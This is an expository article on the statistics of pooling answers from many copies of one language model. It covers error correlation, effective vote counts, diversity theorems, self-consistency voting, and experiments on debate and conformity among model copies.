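In the example, two copies are both right on 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 57.9% of questions. Two independent voters with a competence of 0.69 would both be right on 47.6%. Dividing the difference of 0.103 by 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.214 gives a correlation of ρ ≈ 0.48.

Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that ρ measures how much difficulty varies from question to question, not interaction between the agents. It would be 0 if every question were equally hard, and 1 if the model always got some questions right and always got the rest wrong. ρ therefore depends on both the model and the set of questions. A tester who used only the easier 70% of the questions in the example would find no correlation, even though the agents would still have the same weights.

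The correlation limits how much the vote share settles down as the group grows. Let S be the share of N copies that answer a randomly chosen question correctly. Its variance is

Var(S) = p̄(1 − p̄) · [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

For independent voters, the variance would be p̄(1 − p̄)/N. The effective number of votes is the number of independent voters whose vote share would vary as much as that of the correlated group. Setting the two variances equal gives

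effective number of votes = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Survey statisticians use this formula, which Fortuna and Bertalanič credit to Leslie Kish, because interviewing ten members of one household is less informative than interviewing ten strangers. In the example, three copies count as about 1.5 votes and eleven as about 1.9. However many copies vote, the effective number of votes never exceeds 1/ρ, which is about 2.1 here.

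This number describes how much the vote share varies, not how accurate the majority is. The vote share of a thousand copies varies about as much as that of two or three independent voters, but the copies reach the right majority verdict only 70% of the time, while three independent voters with a competence of 0.69 would do so 77% of the time.

### Opinion leaders, contagion and large groups

Other causes of correlation lead to different limits. A well-known 1989 model by Boland, Proschan and Tong has a single opinion leader. Every voter, including the leader, first forms an independent judgment with competence p. Each other voter then adopts the leader's vote with probability r and otherwise keeps their own.

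If the leader is right, the large majority will be too. If the leader is wrong, another voter can be right only by ignoring the leader and judging correctly, which happens with probability (1 − r)p. The majority can overcome the leader's mistake if this is above 1/2, which means that

r < 1 − 1/(2p)

Dietrich and Spiekermann's survey chapter reports that below this threshold, the majority's accuracy still tends to 1 as the group grows. Above it, a large group is right only when its leader is, so the majority's accuracy tends to p. The threshold is about 0.44 for voters with a competence of 0.9 and about 0.17 for voters with a competence of 0.6.

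A very small correlation between voters can therefore remove the benefit of a large group. If p is 0.6 and r is 0.2, then whenever the leader is wrong, only 48% of the others are right, just under half. A million voters are then right 60% of the time, the same as one voter. The correlation between two followers is r², or 0.04, so the effective number of votes approaches 25 as the group grows. But 25 independent voters with the same competence would be right 85% of the time. In a group of AI agents, the leader might be the agent whose draft all the others read before they vote.

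Influence can also spread from voter to voter. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, reviews work by Sven Berg and Krishna Ladha that models this contagion with an urn. Suppose the urn starts with three balls marked "right" and two marked "wrong". The first voter draws a ball, votes the way it is marked, and returns it with another ball of the same kind. Each later voter does the same, so every vote makes later voters more likely to agree with it. Taken alone, each voter is right with probability 0.6, but the majority of a very large group is right only about 69% of the time.

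Ladha showed in 1992 that a group can still approach certainty if the average covariance between its voters is small enough. The covariance of two voters is the probability that both are right minus what that probability would be if they were independent. Pivato extends the result to many voting rules and to questions with more than two answers, provided the average covariance becomes small as the group grows.

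This condition works for majority voting because the variance of the vote share equals the average covariance over all pairs of voters, including each voter paired with itself. If that average tends to zero, the vote share approaches the voters' average competence. If average competence also stays above 1/2 by some fixed margin, the majority is almost certainly right.

The condition allows strong correlations within small parts of a group. Suppose 10,000 voters form blocs of ten, and each bloc always votes as one but independently of the other blocs. Each voter is perfectly correlated with only nine others, so the average covariance is small, and it falls further as more blocs join. Pivato shows that voters who influence one another through a social network can also meet the condition if the network is not too densely connected.

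Copies that receive the same prompt do not meet the condition that average covariance vanishes as the group grows. The covariance is the same for every pair, 0.103 in the 70/30 example, and adding copies does not change it. Dividing a growing group equally among five differently trained models reduces the average covariance but does not bring it to zero, because each agent still shares its weights with a fifth of the group. Pivato cites a related result by Dietrich and Christian List that if all voters rely on the same few sources, even a very large group can be no more reliable than those sources.

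Pivato's condition is sufficient but not necessary for a group to succeed in the limit. In the opinion-leader model with p = 0.9 and r = 0.4, the average covariance never falls below 0.014. The majority's accuracy still tends to 1, because 54% of the others are right on average even when the leader is wrong. Success in that model depends on whether the common cause can push the expected share of correct votes below one half.

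### Why pairwise correlation does not determine accuracy

Two groups can have the same competence and the same error correlation but differ greatly in how accurately they vote. Each row of the next table describes copies of a different imaginary model answering yes/no questions. In every row, a single copy scores 0.69, the error correlation ρ is between 0.47 and 0.48, and the effective number of votes is at most about 2.1.

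| Competence across questions | 1 copy | 3 copies | 11 copies | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 on 60%, 0.30 on 40% | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 on 70%, 0.20 on 30% | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.85 on 80%, 0.05 on 20% | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Voting makes the first group less accurate, barely affects the second and makes the third much more accurate. The third model's errors are concentrated on a fifth of the questions, where it is almost always wrong, so voting can lose few correct answers there. The first model is often right on its harder questions, but those correct answers are outvoted.

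The case of three voters shows what is missing from ρ. Let m₂ be the probability that two particular voters are both right, and m₃ the probability that all three are. Assume that m₂ is the same for every pair. The probability that exactly two are right is 3(m₂ − m₃), and adding the probability that all three are right gives

majority accuracy = 3m₂ − 2m₃

Competence and ρ together determine m₂ but not m₃. With a competence of 0.69 and a ρ of 0.48, m₃ can be anywhere from about 0.47 to 0.58, so the accuracy of a three-voter majority can be anywhere from 80% down to 58%. The accuracy of a larger group also depends on the probability that four voters are all right, that five are all right, and so on up to the whole group.

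Predicting majority accuracy from competence and pairwise correlation alone requires an assumption about correlations among three or more voters. Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026), in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*, assume that these are zero after accounting for pairwise correlations. In their model, positive correlation always makes a competent jury less accurate. A jury can do worse than a single juror, and adding jurors can make it even less accurate.

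For three voters with a competence of 0.69 and a correlation (ρ) of 0.48, Kaniovski and Zaigraev's formula gives an accuracy of 0.65. The three groups of copies in the table reach 0.68, 0.71 and 0.75. The formula also cannot describe larger groups with the same competence and correlation, because it would give some outcomes negative probabilities. With five voters of this competence, the highest correlation it permits is about 0.41. This limit approaches zero in large juries, so Kaniovski and Zaigraev recommend the formula for committees but not for electorates.

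For copies, ρ does limit how much voting can change. On yes/no questions, Fortuna and Bertalanič prove that

|accuracy of a very large vote − p̄| ≤ 2p̄(1 − p̄)(1 − ρ)

A very large vote raises accuracy on question k from pₖ to 1 if pₖ is above 1/2, lowers it to 0 if pₖ is below 1/2, and leaves it unchanged if pₖ is exactly 1/2. The change is therefore at most the smaller of pₖ and 1 − pₖ, which is never more than 2pₖ(1 − pₖ). Averaging 2pₖ(1 − pₖ) over the questions gives the right-hand side. In the 70/30 example, the bound is 22 percentage points in either direction, and the actual change is a gain of one point. The bound becomes informative when ρ is close to 1. At ρ = 0.97, the top of the range that Fortuna and Bertalanič measured for copies of small open-weight models, it is little more than one point for a model that scores 0.69.

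## The diversity prediction theorem

Pairwise correlations do not determine how accurately a group votes. The mathematics is simpler when agents estimate a quantity and the group takes the mean. The group's squared error then equals its members' average squared error minus their prediction diversity, which is the average squared distance of the individual estimates from the group's mean. The social scientist Scott Page popularized this identity as the diversity prediction theorem. *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (Krogh and Vedelsby, 1994) derived the same result for ensembles of neural networks and called the diversity term "ambiguity".

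For n estimates x₁, …, xₙ with mean x̄, and a true value θ, the identity is

(x̄ − θ)² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

To prove it, split each agent's error into its distance from the group's mean and the mean's own error, xᵢ − θ = (xᵢ − x̄) + (x̄ − θ). Squaring gives

(xᵢ − θ)² = (xᵢ − x̄)² + (x̄ − θ)² + 2(xᵢ − x̄)(x̄ − θ)

Averaging over the agents removes the last term, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. Moving the diversity term to the other side gives the identity. Krogh and Vedelsby's version allows members to have different weights, and the same proof works with weighted averages throughout.

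### Three panels

Suppose that the true value is 100 and that three panels of four agents estimate it.

| Panel | Estimates | Average squared error | Prediction diversity | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 118, 122, 119, 121 | 402.5 | 2.5 | 400 |
| Different models, errors in both directions | 120, 90, 115, 79 | 291.5 | 290.5 | 1 |
| Different models, all too high | 130, 125, 110, 115 | 462.5 | 62.5 | 400 |

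The copies agree closely on a figure about 20 too high, so averaging removes almost none of their error. The models that err in both directions are individually off by 10 to 21, but their mean is 101. The models that all guess too high have 25 times the copies' diversity, but their mean is also 120. Their average squared error and their diversity are both 60 higher than the copies', so the extra diversity only offsets their larger individual errors.

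This is clearer with absolute error, which ignores the direction of an error but does not square it. The copies are off by 20 on average, and so is their mean. The same is true of the models whose estimates are all too high. For the models that err in both directions, the average absolute error is 16.5, but the mean is off by 1. By this measure, averaging helps only when some estimates are too high and others too low.

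### What the identity leaves open

The identity holds for any list of numbers. It doesn't assume that the agents are competent or independent, so it remains true if they guessed at random or copied one another. It guarantees only that the mean's squared error is no larger than the average of the members' squared errors, so the mean can still do worse than the best member. In the example where all the models guess too high, the estimate of 110 has a squared error of 100, while the mean's is 400.

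Prediction diversity doesn't depend on the true value, so an operator can calculate it before anyone knows the answer. It also sets a minimum for the members' average squared error, because the group's own squared error can't be negative. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to choose training examples. They picked the input, out of 800 random ones, on which five networks disagreed most, because the networks had to be making large errors there. The networks learned a test function better from such examples than from random ones. But agreement doesn't show that the members are accurate. The copies' diversity of 2.5 shows only that their average squared error is at least 2.5, and the actual figure is 402.5.

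Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, tells managers that in collective prediction "diversity matters just as much as highly accurate models". Diversity and average squared error do have equal weight in the formula, but changing one estimate usually changes both. Suppose an operator replaces the copy that guessed 121 with another model. If the new model guesses 81, diversity rises from 2.5 to 282.5, and the group's squared error falls from 400 to 100. If the new model guesses 161, diversity rises to 322.5, but the group's squared error rises to 900 because the average squared error roughly triples. Diversity can never exceed the average squared error, so very accurate agents can't disagree much.

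Experiments with trained networks show the same trade-off. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five networks of one design to approximate a square wave, withholding a different part of the 200 training examples from each. They hoped the extra disagreement would outweigh the harm from having less data. When they withheld 40 examples from each network, the group's error was about the same as when they withheld none, and other set-ups produced almost any pattern of results. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) compared groups of small networks with groups of larger ones on images of handwritten digits. The small networks were more diverse, but the groups of larger networks were more accurate because their members made smaller errors. Wood and colleagues therefore advise against maximizing diversity for its own sake.

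### Bias, variance and covariance

The identity describes a set of estimates that agents have already made. Predicting how well a group will do requires treating the estimates as random and averaging over many repetitions. Ueda and Nakano did this in 1996 with the bias-variance-covariance decomposition:

expected squared error of the mean = b̄² + (1/n) · v̄ + (1 − 1/n) · c̄

An agent's bias is its expected estimate minus the true value, and b̄ is the average of these biases. v̄ is the average variance of the agents' estimates. c̄ is the average covariance between two different agents' estimates, which is positive if the agents' estimates tend to be above their own expected values at the same time.

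The formula follows from applying *error = bias² + variance* to the group's mean. The mean has bias b̄, and its variance is 1/n² times the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, which gives the other two terms. Dependence among the estimates affects the mean's squared error only through these pairwise covariances, which is not true of the accuracy of a vote.

As the group grows, the variance term approaches zero and the expected error approaches b̄² + c̄. The formula averages the biases before squaring them, so a bias of +20 can offset a bias of −20. Copies that receive the same prompt have the same bias, so none of it cancels.

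The error that copies share can count as either bias or covariance, depending on what one treats as random. Suppose each training run leaves a model with an offset on some question. Over many runs the offsets average zero, with a variance of 400, and sampling noise adds a variance of 4 to each answer. If only the sampling noise counts as random, four copies of a model whose offset is +20 each have a bias of 20 and a variance of 4, and their covariance is zero. The expected squared error of their mean is therefore 400 + 4/4 = 401. If the training run also counts as random, the bias is zero and each copy's variance is 404. The copies still have the same offset, so their covariance is 400, and the expected squared error is again 401 (404/4 + ¾ × 400).

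Four models from separate training runs with unrelated offsets would have an expected squared error of 101. If something common to their training gave the offsets a covariance of 200, the expected error would be 251, and adding more models of this kind could not bring it below 200.

Wood and colleagues call the gain from differences in bias "disparity". For squared error, it is the average squared bias minus b̄². If the estimates in the table of panels were expected values, a panel's disparity would be zero only if all four of its estimates were equal. Copies with the same prompt have no disparity. Neither do networks of one design trained on different random samples of the same data, because the samples differ only by chance. Separate training of this kind can reduce variance but not bias. Finding the size of a real model's bias requires estimation experiments.

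### Other error measures and votes

The identity applies only to squared error and the ordinary mean. Wood and colleagues note that people often wrongly cite it as the reason all ensembles work. They prove a similar result for a family of other error measures, in which expected error equals average bias plus average variance minus diversity, plus any noise in the question. For this result to hold, the group has to combine its estimates in the way that matches the measure.

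One such measure is the logarithmic penalty for probability forecasts, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The matching method is a normalized geometric mean. For each outcome, it multiplies the n forecasts and takes the nth root, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In an example from Wood and colleagues, forecasts of 0.70 and 0.97 combine to about 0.90, whereas their ordinary mean is 0.835. The geometric mean's penalty is 0.085 below the forecasters' average penalty whether or not the event happens. The ordinary mean's penalty never exceeds the forecasters' average either, but the difference depends on the outcome. In this example, it is 0.013 if the event happens and 0.553 if it doesn't.

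Votes are either right or wrong, and for this measure Wood and colleagues prove that the gain from combining answers always depends on which answer is correct. This holds for any method of combining them. A formula by Brown and Kuncheva shows how it works for a majority vote between two options. Let d be the share of voters who disagree with the majority, and count the group's error as 0 if the majority is right and 1 if it is wrong:

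group error = average error − d, if the majority is right

group error = average error + d, if the majority is wrong

Suppose nine agents split six to three. If the six are right, the average error is 1/3 and the vote reduces it to 0. If the six are wrong, the average error is 2/3 and the vote raises it to 1, because the three correct answers are outvoted. Brown and Kuncheva call the disagreement in the first case good diversity and in the second bad diversity. Voting can therefore raise the error rate above the members' average, which averaging estimates can't do to the squared error. This happened in the earlier example, where copies outvoted their own correct answers on harder questions.

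### Hong and Page's theorem about search

Page is also known for a second diversity theorem, which is about search. Hong and Page (2004) show in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* that a randomly chosen group can beat a group of the individually best agents, which they summarize as "diversity trumps ability". The agents look for the best solution to a problem, and each can continue from where another got stuck, so one agent's discovery can help the whole group even if their errors don't cancel.

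In their simulation, each of 2,000 points on a circle has a random value between 0 and 100. An agent is a list of three different step sizes, such as (1, 4, 11). It looks ahead by each step in turn, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of its three steps leads to one. Agents in a group take turns until none of them can improve the value. With steps of up to 20, there are 6,840 possible agents. Over 50 trials, groups of the ten best agents reached an average value of 93.5, and groups of ten random agents reached 96.1.

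The random group did better even though its members were individually weaker. In a typical run with steps of up to 12, the ten best agents averaged 87.1 when working alone and the ten random ones 85.6. As groups, the best agents reached 93.2 and the random ones 94.7. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* attributes such results to the fact that diverse groups explore more of the possible solutions, while experts tend to search in similar ways. In Hong and Page's simulation, the random group's advantage shrank when both groups had twenty members, because the larger group of best agents was more diverse.

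The theorem concerns agents drawn at random from a pool, where the same agent can come up repeatedly. It makes these assumptions:

- An agent never ends at a worse solution than the one it started from.
- No agent finds the best solution from every starting point.
- At every solution except the best, some agent in the pool can find an improvement.
- One agent is individually better than all the others.

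Hong and Page conclude that, with probability one, there are numbers N₁ and N, with N larger, such that a group of N₁ randomly drawn agents outperforms a group of the best N₁ from N randomly drawn agents. A large enough random group almost certainly contains every agent in the pool, so it can get stuck only at the best solution. If N is much larger than N₁, the best N₁ agents are all copies of the single best agent, so they get stuck wherever that agent does.

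The losing group in this proof consists of identical agents. Hong and Page attribute this to their assumption of a finite number of solutions, and report that the best agents in a more general version are similar but not always identical. Their agents also search deterministically, whereas sampling noise can lead copies of a language model down different paths. Several copies may therefore find more together than one copy does in a single attempt.

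Page lists limits to the result. If the best agent finds the best solution 99.9% of the time, a random group won't outperform a group of the best agents. If the pool has only fifteen agents, the best ten should beat a random ten, because the best ten are bound to be diverse.

### Thompson's objection and the replies

Abigail Thompson argues in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the "diversity trumps ability" theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. Her counterexample has four solutions with values of 1, 2, 2 and 3. One agent can get from the worst solution to the best, but gets stuck at either of the middle two. The other two agents can get from the worst solution to a middle one, but from there they can only move to the other middle one, which is equally good. This satisfies the theorem's diversity assumption, which requires only that some agent can move, even if the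 move brings no improvement. The three agents together do no better than the best one alone. The theorem can be repaired by assuming that no two solutions have the same value.

Thompson argues that the repaired version is trivial. She illustrates this with a pool of six agents, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls almost certainly select all six agents, which by assumption always succeed together. Among the agents selected by 10,000 rolls, the best fifty are almost certainly all copies of the best agent, which by assumption sometimes fails. The conclusion therefore follows almost directly from the assumptions. The setup also requires selecting the same agent many times, which an employer choosing among six applicants can't do.

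She also denies that the theorem explains the simulation. The theorem assumes that some agent can always find an improvement. That assumption is likely to fail in the simulation, because all the agents will probably get stuck at the second-highest point on the circle unless the highest point is within reach of their steps. She attributes the random group's success to randomness. When she reran the simulation with groups that had the highest possible score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

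Kuehn (2017) replies in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* that Thompson's mathematical criticisms are incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, and that she fails to appreciate how social scientists use mathematics. But he finds considerable value in her discussion of randomization. Thompson is right about the counterexample itself, although the theorem needs only a small repair. Another reply, *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, defends diversity as the explanation and calls for clearer ways to measure it.

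The diversity measure is a weak point. It compares two agents' lists of step sizes position by position, so (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) count as completely different. But both agents get stuck at exactly the same points, because an agent stops when none of its steps leads to a higher value, whatever their order. A group of ten can get the highest possible diversity score with only ten step sizes among all its members.

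The number of different step sizes explains the simulation better. In the groups Thompson lists as examples, the ten best agents have ten different step sizes between them, and the ten random agents have nineteen. A group gets stuck only at a point higher than every point its members can check from there. With random values, such a point averages about 92 if they check ten others and about 95 if they check nineteen. These figures are close to the simulated scores of 93.5 and 96.1. Random selection probably helped because it supplied more step sizes, a form of diversity that Hong and Page's measure largely misses.

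This supports their explanation of the simulation, but not a general rule for choosing teams. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* describes a replication of Hong and Page's models and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models don't reliably show when. Romaniega (2023) calls the political theorist Hélène Landemore's argument for democracy, which uses the theorem, invalid and unsound. The theorem shows only that suitable group sizes exist, so it gives an operator little help in choosing between ten copies of a strong model and ten different weaker ones. Earlier research summarized in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* suggests that ability tends to matter more than diversity for hard technical problems, and that diversity matters more when a group estimates a quantity.

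## What happens when copies of one model are pooled

Pooling copies of one model should remove sampling noise but leave shared bias in place. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) showed how large the first effect can be. The method, self-consistency, samples many lines of reasoning from one model and takes the most common final answer. With 40 samples, Google's PaLM-540B solved 74.4% of the grade-school math problems in the GSM8K test, compared with 56.5% when it reasoned once with greedy decoding.

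In one of their problems, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The question is how far he rode between the stops. With greedy decoding, PaLM subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer of 25, one by computing 60 − 20 − 15 and the other by computing 45 − 20. Different correct methods lead to the same number, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones, so the right answer can win the vote even if most attempts fail. On the same test, voting raised the score of UL2-20B, a much weaker model, from 4.1% to 7.3%.

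Wang and colleagues advise starting with five or ten samples, which usually give most of the gain from voting. Part of that gain only recovers accuracy lost by sampling instead of decoding greedily. On AQuA, a multiple-choice algebra test, UL2-20B scored 23.6% with greedy decoding, 19.7% with one random sample and 25.3% with a vote over ten samples. Comparing the vote with a single random sample would therefore overstate the benefit of pooling.

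Varying the prompt helped less than sampling. LaMDA-137B, another Google model, scored 17.1% on GSM8K with greedy decoding. Voting over 40 greedy answers, each generated with the prompt's worked examples in a different order, raised the score to 19.2%, while voting over 40 sampled solutions raised it to 27.7%. Reordering examples is a small change, though, and rewording the question might help more.

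Self-consistency still helps newer small models, but not on every test. Yang and colleagues report that it raised accuracy on GSM8K from 74.2% to 80.8%. On problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition, accuracy rose only from 11.7% to 12.5%.

### When more copies make the vote worse

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) found in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* that a larger vote can be less accurate than a smaller one. They asked GPT-3.5 the same multiple-choice questions up to 1,000 times each. In one test, the model had to decide whether the evidence for each of 500 factual claims supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient. As the number of calls grew, accuracy rose and then fell.

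The average combined questions on which larger votes were more accurate with questions on which they were less accurate. For one claim, GPT-3.5 gave the correct verdict 67% of the time, so a large vote was almost always right. For another, it gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time, so a vote of 101 calls is right only about 1% of the time. Chen and colleagues call a question easy if an infinitely large vote would get it right and hard if it would not.

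Their mathematical model has two options and two kinds of question. A share α of the questions are easy, with competence p₁ above 1/2, and the rest are hard, with competence p₂ below 1/2. Going from K voters to K + 2, with K odd, changes accuracy by a positive multiple of

α(2p₁ − 1)[p₁(1 − p₁)]ᴹ − (1 − α)(1 − 2p₂)[p₂(1 − p₂)]ᴹ, where M = (K + 1)/2

The first term is the gain on easy questions and the second is the loss on hard ones. Extra voters can change only close votes, which in large groups occur mostly on questions with competence near 1/2. If the hard questions are nearer to 1/2 than the easy ones, that is, if p₁ + p₂ is above 1, the gains run out before the losses do, so accuracy rises and then falls, unless hard questions are so common that it falls from the start. If the easy questions are nearer to 1/2, accuracy can fall first and rise later. The printed theorem has some of these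 conditions reversed, but Chen and colleagues' simulations match the version here. Accuracy rose and then fell with competences of 0.85 and 0.4, and fell and then rose with 0.65 and 0.1.

Setting the two terms equal gives the best number of voters, up to rounding:

K* = 2 · log[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / log[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

For the earlier example, where competence is 0.9 on 70% of questions and 0.2 on the rest, this gives 3.9. The nearest odd number is three, which was also the best group size in the table for that example.

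### Votes among up to thirty copies

Fortuna and Bertalanič measured these effects on a larger scale in September 2026. They tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with 3 to 20 billion parameters. Each team had up to 30 copies of one model. The copies first answered separately, then had two rounds in which they could read one another's answers and revise their own. Five tests had definite answers, and a sixth asked for order-of-magnitude estimates. The experiment used about 68 million model responses.

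Almost nothing came of voting on the separate answers. The table gives percentages averaged over the 13 models.

| Test | One copy right | Vote of 30 right | At least one of 30 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 34.3 | 34.3 | 54.4 |
| GSM-Hard (similar problems, larger numbers) | 18.0 | 19.1 | 28.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 29.7 | 32.1 | 47.1 |
| MMLU-Hard (difficult multiple-choice questions) | 52.4 | 52.9 | 67.7 |
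| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 83.1 | 83.7 | 88.4 |

The error correlation ρ between copies ranged from 0.53 to 0.97 across models and tests and averaged 0.78. At that average, even an unlimited number of copies would count as fewer than 1.3 votes.

Fortuna and Bertalanič also checked whether voting works as the theory predicts. For every question, they estimated how often each model gave each answer, using up to 90 answers from the teams of 30. They then simulated teams of every size by drawing answers at random from those frequencies. Across 650 combinations of model, test and team size, the simulated accuracy differed from the observed accuracy by 0.48 percentage points on average. The observed results for all team sizes except 30 came from runs that weren't used to estimate the frequencies. Separate answers from copies therefore behaved like independent draws, and a large vote converged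 on the model's most common answer, which a single copy usually gave already.

The last column of the table shows that the copies often found correct answers that lost the vote. On GSM8K, the share of questions that at least one of 30 copies answered correctly was 20 percentage points higher than the share the vote got right. For multiple-choice questions, some of the difference is probably due to lucky guesses.

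Recovering those answers requires a way to recognize them. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a model that judged complete solutions did no better than majority voting. For teams that had debated, the judge's choices averaged 55.9% accuracy over four tests, compared with 56.3% for the majority's. Their own checker, described earlier, reached 59.9%.

### Why reasoning helps and temperature does not

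Fortuna and Bertalanič prompted the models to give the final answer first and then a short explanation. This helps explain both the low scores and the high correlation. An answer that comes first depends on only a few random draws, and the temperature of 0.4 made those draws less random.

Two of the models, gpt-oss-20b and r1-distill-qwen-14b, reasoned before answering regardless of the prompt. Their average ρ was 0.66, compared with 0.81 for the others. Voting among 30 copies raised their accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 points, while the other models' accuracy changed by between −1.0 and +1.0 points. A long line of reasoning contains hundreds of random draws, so an arithmetic slip in one copy need not occur in another. Self-consistency works for the same reason, and Wang and colleagues found that it helped less when they replaced sentences of reasoning with short equations.

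Two models are a small sample, and they were the most accurate of the 13. The length limit cut off many of r1-distill-qwen-14b's responses, including 44% of its single-copy responses on MATH-500. Some of its gain may therefore come from finished answers outvoting unfinished ones, which would be weak evidence about its reasoning. Still, the other eleven models might well have gained more from voting if they had reasoned first, though Fortuna and Bertalanič did not test this.

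Raising the temperature made the copies' answers more varied but barely improved the accuracy of their vote. Fortuna and Bertalanič ran Qwen2.5-7B on 400 GSM-Hard problems at several temperatures. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0, the average number of different answers among 30 copies rose from 3.3 to 13.0, and ρ fell from 0.92 to 0.75. The share of problems that at least one copy solved rose from 13.5% to 22.8%, but the vote's accuracy rose only from 10.0% to 11.0%. Results on two multiple-choice tests were similar.

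The extra answers were mostly different wrong ones. Changing the temperature does not change the ranking of tokens, so a model that strongly prefers one wrong answer will usually still prefer it. Reasoning can change which answer is most likely. A lower ρ allows a larger gain from voting, but the gain appears only if the correct answer becomes the most common one on more questions.

### Estimates that all miss in the same direction

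The sixth test used Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Fortuna and Bertalanič scored each estimate by its log-error, log₁₀(estimate/true value), so an error of +1 means ten times too high and −1 means ten times too low. They averaged the log-errors within each team, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the estimates. They capped errors at three orders of magnitude so that a few extreme values wouldn't dominate.

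For ten of the models, they separated each question's error into the model's average error on that question, bₖ, and the variance of its answers around that average, σₖ². The expected squared error of a team of N copies is then

average of bₖ² + (average of σₖ²)/N

Bias made up about 87% of a single copy's squared error when the earlier decomposition into bias and variance was applied to each question and averaged, so even an infinitely large team could remove only about 13% of that error. Teams of five reduced the average absolute log-error from 1.84 to 1.73, and teams of 30 reduced it to 1.71. The share of estimates within a factor of ten of the truth rose from 31.6% for one copy to 33.4% for teams of 30.

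A model can have a large bias on individual questions even if it shows none on average. Qwen3-8B's errors averaged −0.04 over all questions, which is close to zero. But it overestimated some quantities and underestimated others, and its copies mostly agreed on each one. Those errors offset each other only in an average across different questions, which doesn't help answer any one of them.

One question asked how far all the people in Australia would reach if they joined hands in a line. The reference answer is about 46 million metres. Four of five copies of Qwen2.5-7B answered between 2.5 and 4 million, and the fifth answered 25 million. The geometric mean of the five answers was about 4.5 million, a tenth of the reference value. All five copies multiplied the population by a person's arm span, but four gave a final answer about ten times smaller than the product in their own explanation.

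Some of the measured bias comes from wrong reference answers. If the reference is off by a factor of a million, every copy appears to make the same error. On 144 of the 529 questions, the ten models' median estimate was more than three orders of magnitude from the reference. Excluding those questions lowered bias's share of the error from 87% to 82%, so bias still accounts for most of it. The exclusion may overcorrect, because it also removes any questions on which the reference was right and the models were all badly wrong.

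### When copies read one another's answers

Letting the copies revise their answers helped much more than voting. On GSM8K, the accuracy of five-copy teams rose from 34.1% before revision to 61.9% after two rounds. The number of peers hardly mattered. Revision added 26.5 points for a copy with one peer and 26.6 for a copy with 29. On GSM-Hard, the gains were 14.2 and 14.0 points.

This suggests that most of the benefit came from letting the models reason before answering, which they had not done in the first round. In one example, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B answered that a house needed six logs to stay warm, then calculated in its explanation that it needed four. In the next round it corrected its answer, and its peer, which had made a reasoning error, adopted the correct calculation. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not separate the benefit of revising from the benefit of seeing a peer's answer,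 because they had no condition in which copies revised without peers.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, had included such a condition. It compared three kinds of revision in teams of up to 30. In debate, each copy read the others' answers. In self-correction, it read only its own previous answer. In a placebo condition, it read answers to unrelated questions, about as long as those in the debate. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM-Hard started at about 10% and rose by 18.2 points with self-correction and 16.4 with debate. The placebo produced nearly the same variety of answers as self-correction. On all three of the paper's tests, debate and self-correction differed in accuracy by no more than five points.

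Communication also made the copies more alike. Bertalanič and Fortuna model this by assuming that a copy with a minority answer switches to the team's most common answer with probability a for each peer that gives it. If most copies already agree, each round with k peers multiplies the remaining disagreement by about (1 − a)ᵏ, and t rounds multiply it by about (1 − a)ᵏᵗ. Two peers for six rounds should therefore have the same effect as four peers for three. Among ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B on GSM-Hard, the agreement scores were 0.66 and 0.69. The prediction was less accurate for a single round.

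Nothing in this model makes the most common answer correct. In the experiment, more copies switched from wrong to right than from right to wrong, so communication still helped on average. But conformity can also lead a copy to abandon a correct answer. When the copies in the Australian example revised their estimates, the one with 25 million metres noted that most of its peers were near 4 million. It then divided its own correct calculation by ten and answered 4 million, despite a statement in its prompt that consensus was not the goal.

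Shared mistakes may have more influence in larger teams. After two rounds of revision in the September study, six of the 13 models were significantly less accurate in teams of 30 than in teams of five, by up to 3 points. Three were more accurate and four showed no clear change. The largest declines were on multi-step problems, which fits Fortuna and Bertalanič's suggestion that when several agents share a wrong intermediate result, the others adopt it. They did not test this explanation directly.

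### A law for effective team size

The Ringelmann effect, after which Bertalanič and Fortuna named their paper, is the tendency of people to contribute less each as a group grows. They propose a similar law for AI agents. It starts from the formula for the effective number of votes but lets the correlation fall as the team grows, as c · N^(−β). The share of the team that counts is then

effective team size / N = 1 / [1 + c(N − 1) · N^(−β)]

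If β is 0, the correlation stays constant and the effective size never exceeds 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but more and more slowly. If β is 1 or more, it eventually grows in proportion to the number of agents.

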